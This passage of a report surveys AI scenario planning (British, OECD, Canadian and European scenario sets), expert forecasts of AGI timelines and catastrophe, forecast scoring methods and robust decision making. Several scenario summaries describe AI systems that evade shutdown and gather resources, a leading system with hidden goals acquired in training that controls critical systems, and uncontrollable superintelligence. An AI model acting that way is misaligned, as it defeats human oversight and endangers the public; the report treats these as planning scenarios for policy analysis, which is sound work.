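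The debatable row is harder to judge. The office expects less capable AI to displace fewer workers, but its Open Frontier scenario combines the lowest capability score with a middling score for job losses, as companies in the most exposed industries lay off junior staff. Striking out a combination gives it a probability of zero, so analysts should do this only for real contradictions and keep futures that merely seem less likely. Even the rule about adoption depends on where "low" ends, since the office thinks uneven adoption could still eliminate many jobs.

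### The 2026 update

The first set of scenarios quickly became outdated. According to METR figures cited by the Government Office for Science, the length of software tasks that leading models could complete about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes of human work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The low extreme for 2030 was AI that only responds to requests, but companies were already selling agents that carried out long tasks on their own.

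In the update, the office made labor displacement a sixth uncertainty. It had been part of adoption, which mixed up how widely people use AI with how AI affects their jobs. The office also grouped its scenarios by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty.

| Scenario | AI progress | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
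|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slows | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Takes off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are rough. A capability score of 1 still means AI substantially more capable than in 2026, and the office gives Slow Burn a 3 for access in one place and a 2 in another.

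In Slow Burn, shortages of computing power and specialized data slow progress after 2028. AI writes nearly all code, but skilled people are still better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended work, and employers often limit what AI may do on its own. In Open Frontier, AI is as capable as in Slow Burn, but models whose weights anyone can download come close to the best private ones. This makes AI cheap but also lets criminals easily remove the safeguards. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown.

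In both the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, companies mainly use AI to produce more, and unemployment is stable. In Transformation Economy, most companies automate many of their remote jobs from 2029, only half of the workers they replace find new jobs, and much of the profit leaves Britain.

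In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The leading system picked up hidden goals during training and now controls critical systems, because people in an arms race dismissed the warnings. Britain's risk register has no scenario in which people lose control of AI, and Take-Off partly fills that gap. It is less useful for emergency planning, because the office covers the most devastating harms only in a brief outlook for the 2030s and doesn't describe a sequence of events that planners could interrupt.

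### What five scenarios leave out

The table of scores makes some gaps easy to find. The only scenario with top capability also has the lowest security, so an official can't use the set to test how a tax on automation would work if AI were superhuman but safe. In the 2023 set, the scenario Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge combined top capability with a safety score of 4. But its story already involved a risk of misaligned AI, so the office lowered the score to 1 and merged in another scenario. This made the story more consistent but removed the combination of top capability and higher safety from the set.

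International cooperation was high in half of the original 32 combinations, but none of the five scenarios chosen in 2023 scored above 3 for it, whereas one scenario in 2026 does.

The scenarios also differ in too many ways for a reader to isolate causes. Augmented Growth has far fewer job losses than Transformation Economy, but it also has more cooperation, more leading developers and tighter limits on computing power. A reader therefore can't tell from the comparison whether international safety standards save jobs. Planners who want to know the effect of one feature need two scenarios that differ only in that feature.

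### Three other sets

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, comes closer to this. Its main variable is the pace of AI progress, which can stall, slow, continue or accelerate. It scores AI in each trajectory on nine human abilities, from language to robotics, and gives each trajectory two variants. The AGI variant of the fastest trajectory, for example, differs mainly in that AI also matches people at physical work. Variants like this make it easier to see the effect of a single change. But the scenarios cover only what AI can do, so anyone interested in jobs, safety or international politics has to add those.

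A Canadian set of scenarios focuses on security. In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, and the government's Privy Council Office held a workshop for about 30 officials, researchers and people from the AI industry. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, combines five rates of progress, two levels of human control and three options for the number of leading developers, and keeps five of the 30 resulting combinations. In one, AI stalls at its current level. In another, AI is advanced but controllable, and leaves society vulnerable in other ways. In the other three, someone has built superintelligence by 2030, and either rival powers each control one, a single power controls the only one, or nobody can control it.

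Cass-Beggs and da Mota think people are very unlikely to be able to control a superintelligence, at least if it arrives that soon. They include the controlled versions anyway because some companies and policymakers are aiming for them. Their set therefore covers AI that is both extremely capable and obedient, which the British set does not.

The traditional two-axis method crosses the two most important uncertainties to get four futures, as Wack's team did in France with gas supplies and oil regulations. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* introduces its scenarios with two axes: whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one dominant developer leads or several compete. It has five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings.

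In Plateau, for example, a fictional company called FrontierAI stakes its future on a huge training run in 2027. In one ending, the run disappoints, investors leave, and people go on to use cheap, modest AI. In the other, the run succeeds, a competitor releases a similar model with open weights, and outsiders remove its safeguards and set off a wave of cyberattacks. Because both endings share a beginning, readers can see which event separates them and watch for it.

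The two axes are mostly there to help readers follow the scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations built the scenarios using morphological analysis with nine yes-or-no variables, because it wanted more dimensions than two axes allow. This gave 512 possible combinations, which the team narrowed down by removing those with pairs or triplets that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy.

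Excluding a possible future because it seems irrelevant is risky. The centre left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse because it thought misuse mattered more to policymakers and wanted to limit the number of scenarios. It says it did not leave them out for being unlikely. An official who used the set to assess a ban on such models would find large-scale misuse in every future where powerful open models exist, so the ban would never look unnecessary.

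Definitions can exclude futures by accident. Unless there is a treaty, the centre rules out any scenario that combines a "clear front-runner", at least a year ahead of everyone else, with a "narrow" American lead over China. It defines a narrow lead as less than a year in one place and at least a year in another. If narrow means less than a year, the rule also excludes a future in which a Chinese company is more than a year ahead, because the American lead would be negative and therefore less than a year. If narrow means at least a year, an American front-runner would meet both conditions, so the two would not contradict each other.

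### How many scenarios, and how extreme

The British, Canadian and European projects all started with at least 30 combinations and ended with five main scenarios. Five is a compromise between covering more possibilities and keeping readers' attention. The Centre for Future Generations set a limit of ten stories to avoid overwhelming people. A minister may remember only two or three, while a team checking a policy over several weeks could work through all 13 combinations that survived the British consistency checks. Publishing the rejected combinations along with the final set is therefore useful, because another team may need one of them.

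Cass-Beggs and da Mota deliberately favor extreme scenarios, which they consider more challenging and more neglected. They argue that even if AGI or superintelligence had only a 5 percent chance of arriving within five years, it would be irresponsible for a government to have no plan. This is a good reason to include at least one such scenario, but not a reason to devote three of the five to superintelligence, and a reader could take that share to mean it has a 60 percent chance. A better reason to include all three is that they call for different responses. Rival powers might need an arms-control agreement, a single power would need checks on how it used its AI, and preventing an uncontrollable system means stopping anyone from building it.

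A set of scenarios should also cover the good end of the range. In 2023 the British office left out any largely favorable future because most of its experts thought reaching one would take government action. In 2026 it added a scenario called Augmented Growth to balance risks and opportunities. A set of only bad scenarios can show whether a policy protects people, but it is a poor test of what people would lose under the policy if things were going well.

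### Leaving out policy and probability

Both British sets of scenarios assume that the UK government does nothing new about AI, so that officials can see what difference a new policy, such as a licensing law, would make. But the office acknowledged in its first report that it was implausible for the government to do nothing before 2030. As with RCP8.5, comparing a policy with such a baseline can overstate what the policy achieves.

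The assumption is also hard to keep to. In Augmented Growth, allies including the "Five Eyes" countries have agreed on shared safety standards for the most capable AI. Britain is one of the Five Eyes, so the scenario seems to include an important British policy after all. An official using it to test whether Britain should support such standards would find that the decision had already been made.

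The Centre for Future Generations includes government reactions in its scenarios. In Plateau, the United States, the European Union and China respond to cyberattacks by hurriedly banning the open publication of models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. This makes the story more believable but harder to use for testing such a ban, because it doesn't show what would have happened without one.

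None of the four sets includes probabilities for its scenarios. The British office calls likelihood outside the scope of its report, and the Centre for Future Generations considered estimating it but decided to keep attention on the decisions that lead to each outcome. The five British scenarios would also be hard to assign probabilities to, because they are not mutually exclusive. The office expects the real future to include elements of each, and one scenario could turn into another. Someone would have to draw boundaries between them before giving them probabilities that add up to 100 percent. The office does make some general judgments of likelihood, such as that AI systems will likely operate more autonomously by 2030.

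### How sets of scenarios go wrong

Scenario planners often worry that readers will treat the middle scenario as the forecast. Readers could easily do this with the British trajectories, because "continued" progress sits between a slowdown and a take-off and sounds like the default. The middle may be a sensible guess, since the experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted for the OECD mostly described 2030 performance levels that matched the two middle trajectories. But those experts had little confidence in their predictions and thought a wide range of outcomes plausible, so a reader who considers only the middle would miss the rest of that range.

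Montgomery and Nelson, in their critique for the Brookings Institution, argue more broadly that officials often fix on one scenario even when they have several. They say leaving out probabilities doesn't prevent this, because people will still treat some scenarios as likelier than others. They also think having several scenarios can make officials more uncertain about which is most likely. These arguments come from general research on judgment and from historical cases, so they are good reasons for concern but don't show how often readers of AI scenarios fix on one.

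The variables can also leave out something important. The Centre for Future Generations excluded job losses from its nine variables because it thought they depended largely on how autonomous AI becomes. The British scenarios suggest otherwise, since AI is equally capable in two of them, but one has stable employment and the other has recession-level unemployment. The British office admits that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, but includes it only as part of one of its six uncertainties. It also generally assumes that people will use AI more as it becomes more capable, though it concedes that laws, habits or high prices could prevent this.

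Scenarios about AI go out of date within months. The Centre for Future Generations published its scenarios in July 2025 in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). In one of them, Plateau, progress has flattened by late 2026 and investors are losing interest in ever-larger models. The OECD trajectories use information up to October 2025, and in the slowest one AI stays at roughly the level it had reached by then. METR's November 2026 report found that Anthropic's models had improved faster since October 2025 than before, so neither scenario describes what happened. Progress could still stall at a higher level, but planners who want to prepare for that need a new scenario with more capable AI.

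### Whether the exercises improve decisions

The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used its first set of scenarios to test policies and that they are in regular demand. This shows that officials find them useful, but not that the resulting policies are better. Shell's experience before the 1973 oil crisis is more encouraging, but it is a single case. Dark Winter more strongly supports a narrower claim, that an exercise can reveal specific weaknesses which others can then check.

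Some scenarios may also have done harm. Montgomery and Nelson cite the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher, who found that 90 percent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although one was very unlikely. Planning for a surprise attack encouraged the military to keep nuclear weapons ready to launch within minutes, which made an accidental war more likely. The scenarios were not the only reason for that policy, but the example shows how a set with too little variety can make another danger worse.

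Fiction has influenced policy as well. President Bill Clinton increased spending on defenses against biological weapons after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel with a biologically implausible premise. The spending may still have been worthwhile, but the example shows that leaders can set priorities for poor reasons. After watching the film *WarGames*, Ronald Reagan asked how secure the country's nuclear command system was, which was a sensible question even if a film prompted it.

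To keep scenarios realistic, Montgomery and Nelson recommend changing as little about the world as possible and avoiding heroic assumptions about technology. They also want scenarios to be creative enough to suggest something new. The advice on realism is hard to apply to AI. According to the METR figures that the British office cites, the tasks that leading models could complete became 180 times longer in less than two years. A cautious writer in early 2024 might well have rejected such growth as a heroic assumption.

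A government could test the value of scenarios more directly. It could give several teams of officials the same evidence about AI, give half the teams a set of scenarios as well, and ask every team to write a plan. Reviewers who didn't know which teams had used the scenarios could then compare how many serious weaknesses each plan overlooked. Few scenario exercises are evaluated this way, even though it would not require waiting until 2030.

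## Putting probabilities and ranges on outcomes

The British scenario team left likelihood out of its reports, but an official deciding whether a safety measure is worth its cost needs some idea of how likely the harm is. Advanced AI has no long track record from which to estimate probabilities, so nearly all available estimates come from asking people. Their answers can differ by decades depending on how researchers ask the question.

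### From a question to a range

A useful forecasting question is precise enough to settle later. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave even odds that this would happen by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the suspension didn't count, even though many people would call it a restriction, because Anthropic had already released the models.

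Each forecaster usually gives three values for a date or quantity. Someone who answers 2029, 2036 and 2060 for the arrival of AGI might mean that AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2029, an even chance of arriving by 2036, and a 10 percent chance of arriving after 2060 or not at all. The years from 2029 to 2060 are then an 80 percent interval.

Researchers can also name the years and ask respondents for the probabilities. The two formats produce different curves, though they should produce the same one. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) used both to ask when machines would outperform people at every task. Respondents asked for years put the 50 percent point 17 years away on average, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

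Forecasters also contradict themselves. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people for economic forecasts, both overall and under several scenarios for AI progress. Someone who expects 61 percent of adults to be in the labor force if AI progress is slow, and less if it is faster, can't sensibly expect 63 percent overall. The researchers checked for such inconsistencies and let people correct them, but this made little difference to the combined results.

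The result also depends on how the answers are combined. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 60, 10 and 2 percent. The median is 10 percent and the mean is 24 percent. The median would stay the same if the first forecaster went up to 95 percent, which is an advantage if that person is careless but a drawback if they know something the others don't.

The same choice affects ranges. Karger and colleagues mainly report separate medians of everyone's low, middle and high values, because this averages out individual errors. To show disagreement, they also fit a distribution to each person's answers and average the distributions. For US economic growth in the late 2040s after rapid AI progress, the top of the economists' 80 percent range is 7 percent a year by the first method and 8.4 percent by the second. The first range describes a typical economist's uncertainty, while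 the second also includes disagreement between economists, which can be large. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts.

### Scoring a probability and an interval

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives an example. In a survey run by the AI Digest, 421 people forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for its models in several areas during 2025. OpenAI did so in the three areas below.

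| Risk area | Median forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 30% | (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | (1 − 0.65)² = 0.12 |
| Average | | 0.26 |

The median forecasts did slightly worse than answering 50 percent every time, because of the miss on the weapons question. But three questions are far too few to judge anyone by.

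The Brier score, on which lower is better, also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes an event has a 30 percent chance can expect a score of 0.21 for saying 30 percent, 0.25 for saying 50 percent and 0.30 for saying zero.

Intervals need a different check, called coverage. If a forecaster gives 90 percent intervals for 20 quantities, about 18 should contain the true value. If only 11 do, the coverage is 55 percent and the intervals are much too narrow. If the questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly less than once in 10,000 attempts.

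Overconfidence of this kind is common. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges they were 98 percent sure contained the answers to factual questions, and about 43 percent of the true answers fell outside those ranges. Readers should therefore mentally widen a 90 percent interval from someone with no record of how often their intervals contain the true answer.

Questions in AI forecasting are seldom independent. Someone who underestimates AI progress in general may be wrong about mathematics, coding and company revenue, so nine misses may come from one mistake.

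Forecasters could achieve perfect coverage by giving uselessly wide ranges. A common scoring rule discourages this by adding the width of the interval to a penalty for missing, which for a 90 percent interval is 20 times the distance of the miss. Lower scores are again better. If an event happens in 2043, the range 2028 to 2040 scores 12 + 20 × 3 = 72 and the range 2027 to 2055 scores 28, so the wider range scores better. If the event had happened in 2035, the narrower range would have scored better, with 12 against 28.

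### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

Grace and colleagues received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, about 15 percent of the people they contacted. They fitted a curve to each person's three answers about when machines will outperform humans at every task, then averaged the curves. The average curve reaches a probability of 10 percent in 2027 and 50 percent in 2047. Journalists and analysts often call 2047 the median answer, which is not strictly correct because the date comes from the average curve.

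A separate group answered about the full automation of labor, and their average curve doesn't reach 50 percent until 2116. The two definitions are very similar. One requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other requires the same for every occupation. Both concern what is feasible, not what employers adopt. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap between the two forecasts is hard to justify.

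Grace and colleagues don't know why the questions about tasks and occupations got different answers. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations had first considered particular workers, such as truck drivers and surgeons, which may have reminded them of obstacles. Some may also have considered adoption, despite instructions not to.

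Sarma and colleagues estimate that different wordings of a single definition change answers by 10 to 15 years. The two answers to the question about tasks, 17 and 34 years, differ by slightly more than that. But even the later answer was earlier than the 2022 survey's combined estimate of 37 years, so the shift toward earlier dates was probably real, though the dates themselves are unreliable.

### The tournament and its first results

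The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was meant to improve, through argument, on the first thoughts that surveys collect. It ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. But the specialists and superforecasters did not persuade each other about AI. The median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38 percent.

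The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so the superforecasters' Brier score was about 0.95 and the specialists' about 0.84. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and specialists 24.6 percent.

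The specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, for example, but the superforecasters came closer. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend, although taking the group's median improved accuracy considerably. Most importantly, people's accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. The scores therefore give little reason to prefer an extinction estimate of 3 percent to one of 0.38 percent, or the reverse.

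The AI Digest survey had a similar result. The half of its respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no better at predicting 2025 than those who expected it later. Respondents overall predicted several benchmark scores well. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40 percent, and the best model scored 40.7 percent. They were less accurate about real-world effects, predicting $16 billion in combined annualized revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

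### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

LEAP surveys computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In one of its first questions, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would choose each description in 2030 as the best match. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23 percent. The institute at first reported this as a probability, then corrected the wording after readers objected. An expert who is certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who sees a 23 percent chance that everyone will.

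In a separate study between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked economists and superforecasters for probabilities of much the same scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, economists gave 38.6 percent to slow progress, 47.4 percent to moderate progress and 14.0 percent to rapid progress. Superforecasters gave 45.0 percent to slow progress and 12.6 percent to rapid progress.

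Respondents disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. Among AI specialists, the middle half of the probabilities for slow progress ran from 16.5 to 60 percent. The scenario labels can also be misleading. According to METR's figures for February 2026, leading models completed about half of the software tasks that take a person 12 hours. METR's tasks are tidier than freelance work, but the software part of the "slow" scenario for 2030 may have been close to coming true before the survey ended. Respondents who expected less progress than the "slow" scenario described still had to choose it because it was the slowest option.

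In April and May 2026, respondents to LEAP's eighth wave forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065.

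But these dates assume that the panel will agree before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80 percent chance. The overall chance by 2050 is roughly 80 percent of 50 percent, or 40 percent. It reaches 50 percent only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent, which happens around 2057 if the conditional chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. A headline that gives 2050 as the experts' median overstates their confidence.

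The panel's record so far is mixed. In the same wave, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 percent reliability. METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. Mathematics was a bigger surprise. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), conducted in August and September 2025, the institute asked about the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. The researchers in the 2023 survey had estimated a 50 percent chance of AI solving this kind of problem within 27 years.

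*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published by Understanding AI, reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, and that it was found with the company's AI. If the chance had been the same every year, the LEAP forecast would have implied about a 7 percent chance of this happening so soon. That is not low enough to prove the panel wrong, but like the Olympiad result, it is evidence that these groups have expected AI to progress too slowly in mathematics.

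The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophe, which the institute defined as the death of more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave a 2 percent chance that AI will cause such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and a 10 percent chance if it is rapid. Experts considered smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance of an AI-driven event killing at least 50 people or causing $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median member of the public gave 35 percent.

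### The spread of opinion in late 2026

Two well-informed people published very different forecasts in November 2026. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, provisionally put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, gave 2040 as his median date for full automation in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

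| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |
| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |

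These figures conflict less than they seem to. Legg uses "minimal AGI" to mean roughly an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which is a much lower bar than full automation, so one person could consistently accept both Legg's 65 percent and Erdil's 2040. The probability of something happening before 2028 also isn't enough to work out a median date. The LEAP experts answered months before the Riemann proof and METR's November report on Anthropic, so some of them may have changed their minds.

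Forecasters still disagree. The AI Futures Project's forecasters give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will at least match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Erdil gives a lower probability to a fairly similar milestone even with an extra year, though that milestone is somewhat harder to meet because it requires an intelligence explosion. Epoch AI traces much of the difference between Erdil and Eli Lifland, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, to how informative they think benchmarks are about progress toward human-level AI, so two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still differ by decades on when human-level AI will arrive.

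### Whether to put a number on extinction

The surveys give plenty of support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that probabilities of extinction from AI are too weakly grounded to guide policy. Grace and colleagues asked one group of researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and the median was 5 percent. They asked another group for the probability that this would happen because people were unable to control advanced AI, and the median was 10 percent, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause such an outcome. People made the same mistake when they judged that Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

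Other wording effects are far larger. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. The median estimate was 5 percent when they answered with a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but no one has shown that their estimates are free of these effects.

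Scoring can't settle the matter either, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts after extinction. If extinction doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 3 percent gets a Brier score of 0.0009 and one who said 0.38 percent gets 0.00001. The difference is negligible, and there will be no series of similar cases over which it could add up.

Forecasters reply that every decision implies a probability, even if nobody states one. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would prevent a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe that officials value at $100 trillion. The measure is worth buying if the chance of the catastrophe is higher than 1 in 10,000. Officials who reject it as too expensive are acting as if the chance were lower. Stating the probability at least lets other people challenge it.

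This is a good argument against treating silence as neutral, but it proves less than some forecasters want. Officials might reject the measure because they doubt it would work, or because they think a government has no right to impose it. A decision can also imply a probability that no evidence supports. The argument shows that officials have to judge likelihood somehow, but not that they should use the median from a survey.

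Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is most serious for expensive measures. The $1 billion program is worth funding whether the probability is 0.38 or 3 percent. If it cost $100 billion, it would be worth funding only if the probability were above 1 percent, and officials cannot tell from the evidence which group to believe.

### Using short-run questions to update scenarios

Convergence Analysis, which favors scenario planning for AI, accepts that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, so planners will eventually have to judge which scenarios are more likely. To do this, they can use Scoblic and Tetlock's method of drawing short-run questions from each scenario, forecasting the answers, and checking those forecasts against events. As the answers come in, planners raise the probability of the scenarios that fit them best.

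Suppose planners start with the economists' probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress. They ask whether AI systems will be completing several-week software projects on their own by the end of 2027, one of the signposts that Sarma and colleagues suggest. The chances of a yes in each scenario are invented.

| Scenario | Probability now | Chance of a yes in this scenario | Probability after a yes | Probability after a no |
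|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 10% | 11% | 54% |
| Moderate | 47% | 40% | 53% | 44% |
| Rapid | 14% | 90% | 36% | 2% |

The chance of both rapid progress and a yes is 14 percent of 90 percent, or 12.6 percent. Adding the corresponding products for the other scenarios gives a 35.3 percent chance of a yes overall. If the answer is yes, the probability of rapid progress becomes 12.6 divided by 35.3, or about 36 percent.

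Planners can act before the end of 2027. If forecasters raise their probability of a yes from 35 to 60 percent in the meantime, the probability of rapid progress rises to about 22 percent, which might be enough to justify an early start on preparations that take a long time.

The method depends on choosing good questions. If a question had a 40 percent chance of resolving yes in every scenario, its answer would not change the probability of any scenario, however accurately people forecast it. Planners also need several questions, because one can resolve oddly, as the question about restricting AI releases nearly did. They shouldn't count closely related questions as separate evidence, since two coding tests whose scores usually rise together provide little more evidence than one.

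Some researchers have begun to ask questions in this conditional form. METR (2025) ran a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute in which eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters considered hypothetical test results. One question was how likely AI progress would be to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. If such a result occurred, planners would already have an estimate of what it meant, made before anyone had an interest in dismissing the result.

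Planners can use the result to estimate harm. LEAP's experts gave a 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 after slow progress and 10 percent after rapid progress. If the figure for moderate progress lies between these, the economists' probabilities imply an overall chance of roughly 3 to 7 percent. A yes to the software question would raise this to between 5 and 9 percent, and a no would lower it to between 2 and 6 percent. The calculation is rough because it combines medians and averages from different groups. The method is also limited because the software question can shift probability between the scenarios, but the 2 and 10 percent remain matters of judgment.

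Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to ask conditional questions about policies, such as how different investments or diplomatic agreements would change the expected path of AI. Suppose forecasters put the chance of catastrophe after rapid AI progress at 10 percent without mandatory safety testing and 8 percent with it. An official could then compare the cost of testing with the value of a two-point reduction in risk.

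## Choosing actions that hold up across scenarios

Robust decision making lets planners choose between actions without first agreeing on how likely each future is. They identify the futures in which each action would fail, then ask whether anyone considers those futures likely enough to matter. People who disagree about the probabilities sometimes favor the same action.

### How robust decision making works

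The method grew out of debates at RAND about computer simulations of combat. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, skeptics at RAND challenged the simulations' advocates to predict how the war would go. The advocates declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction. The skeptics questioned the value of insight from models whose predictions nobody trusted.

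RAND researchers later found a way to use such models without trusting any single run. They run a model many times under different assumptions and look for plans that do well in most of the runs. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025), Robert Lempert, who helped develop the method, describes its aim as improving decisions rather than predictions.

Planners start by listing the actions they could take, the uncertainties they can't control and the measures for judging the results. For a government preparing for advanced AI, one action might be to build a laboratory for testing AI systems. The uncertainties might include how fast AI improves and how quickly officials notice a problem, and the measures might be deaths and cost. The planners also need a model, usually a computer program, that calculates each action's score on those measures for any combination of the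 uncertainties.

They then run each action through hundreds or thousands of combinations and mark the ones in which it misses its goals. They use a statistical program to look for the simplest conditions that separate the failures from the successes. They might find, for example, that a plan for shutting down escaped AI systems fails mainly when AI progress is fast and cloud companies take more than a week to respond. Those conditions amount to a scenario based on the weaknesses of a particular plan, unlike the British government's scenarios.

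Finally, the planners revise the plan to deal with those weaknesses and test it again. They can also search for futures that would overturn their conclusions. In an early study of climate policy, Robalino and Lempert tested carbon taxes and technology subsidies in 1,611 futures and concluded that a combination of the two was usually the more robust choice. While they wrote up the results, a computer program searched for plausible futures that would prove them wrong and found none.

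### A water plan in 200 drier futures

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California. Its 2005 plan was to use 75 percent more groundwater by 2025 and to recycle more than six times as much wastewater. The agency was confident the plan would work if the climate stayed the same, but it had not considered climate change. Projections from 21 climate models suggested that winter rain and snow could increase by roughly 10 percent but were more likely to decrease, by up to 20 percent.

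RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes how researchers tested the plan with a computer model of the region's water flows. They varied the climate, demand growth, the price of imported water, the behavior of the groundwater basin and the agency's success in meeting its own deadlines. For each future, they added up 35 years of supply costs and the cost of any shortages. They counted the plan as a failure if the total exceeded $3.75 billion, about 20 percent more than the total if all the agency's assumptions held.

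The plan failed in nearly 120 of 200 futures with declining precipitation. It was likely to fail only when three conditions occurred together: a large drop in precipitation, a large effect of climate change on imported water, and less water seeping naturally into the groundwater basin. The agency could therefore watch for these conditions instead of worrying about every uncertainty in the model.

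The researchers then tested eight revised plans. In four, the agency made some improvements immediately and never changed the plan again. In the other four, it also checked its average water reserves over five years and took further steps, such as capturing more storm water, if those reserves fell below a set level. Adding only these checks and later steps to the original plan cut failures from about 120 to 30. Making all the improvements at once removed almost all failures but would have required more staff time and political effort at the start.

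The count of 120 failures is useful for comparing plans tested against the same 200 futures. It does not mean that the plan had a 60 percent chance of failing, because the researchers left out every future in which precipitation stayed the same or increased, and they chose the rest to cover the plausible combinations, not to match their likelihood.

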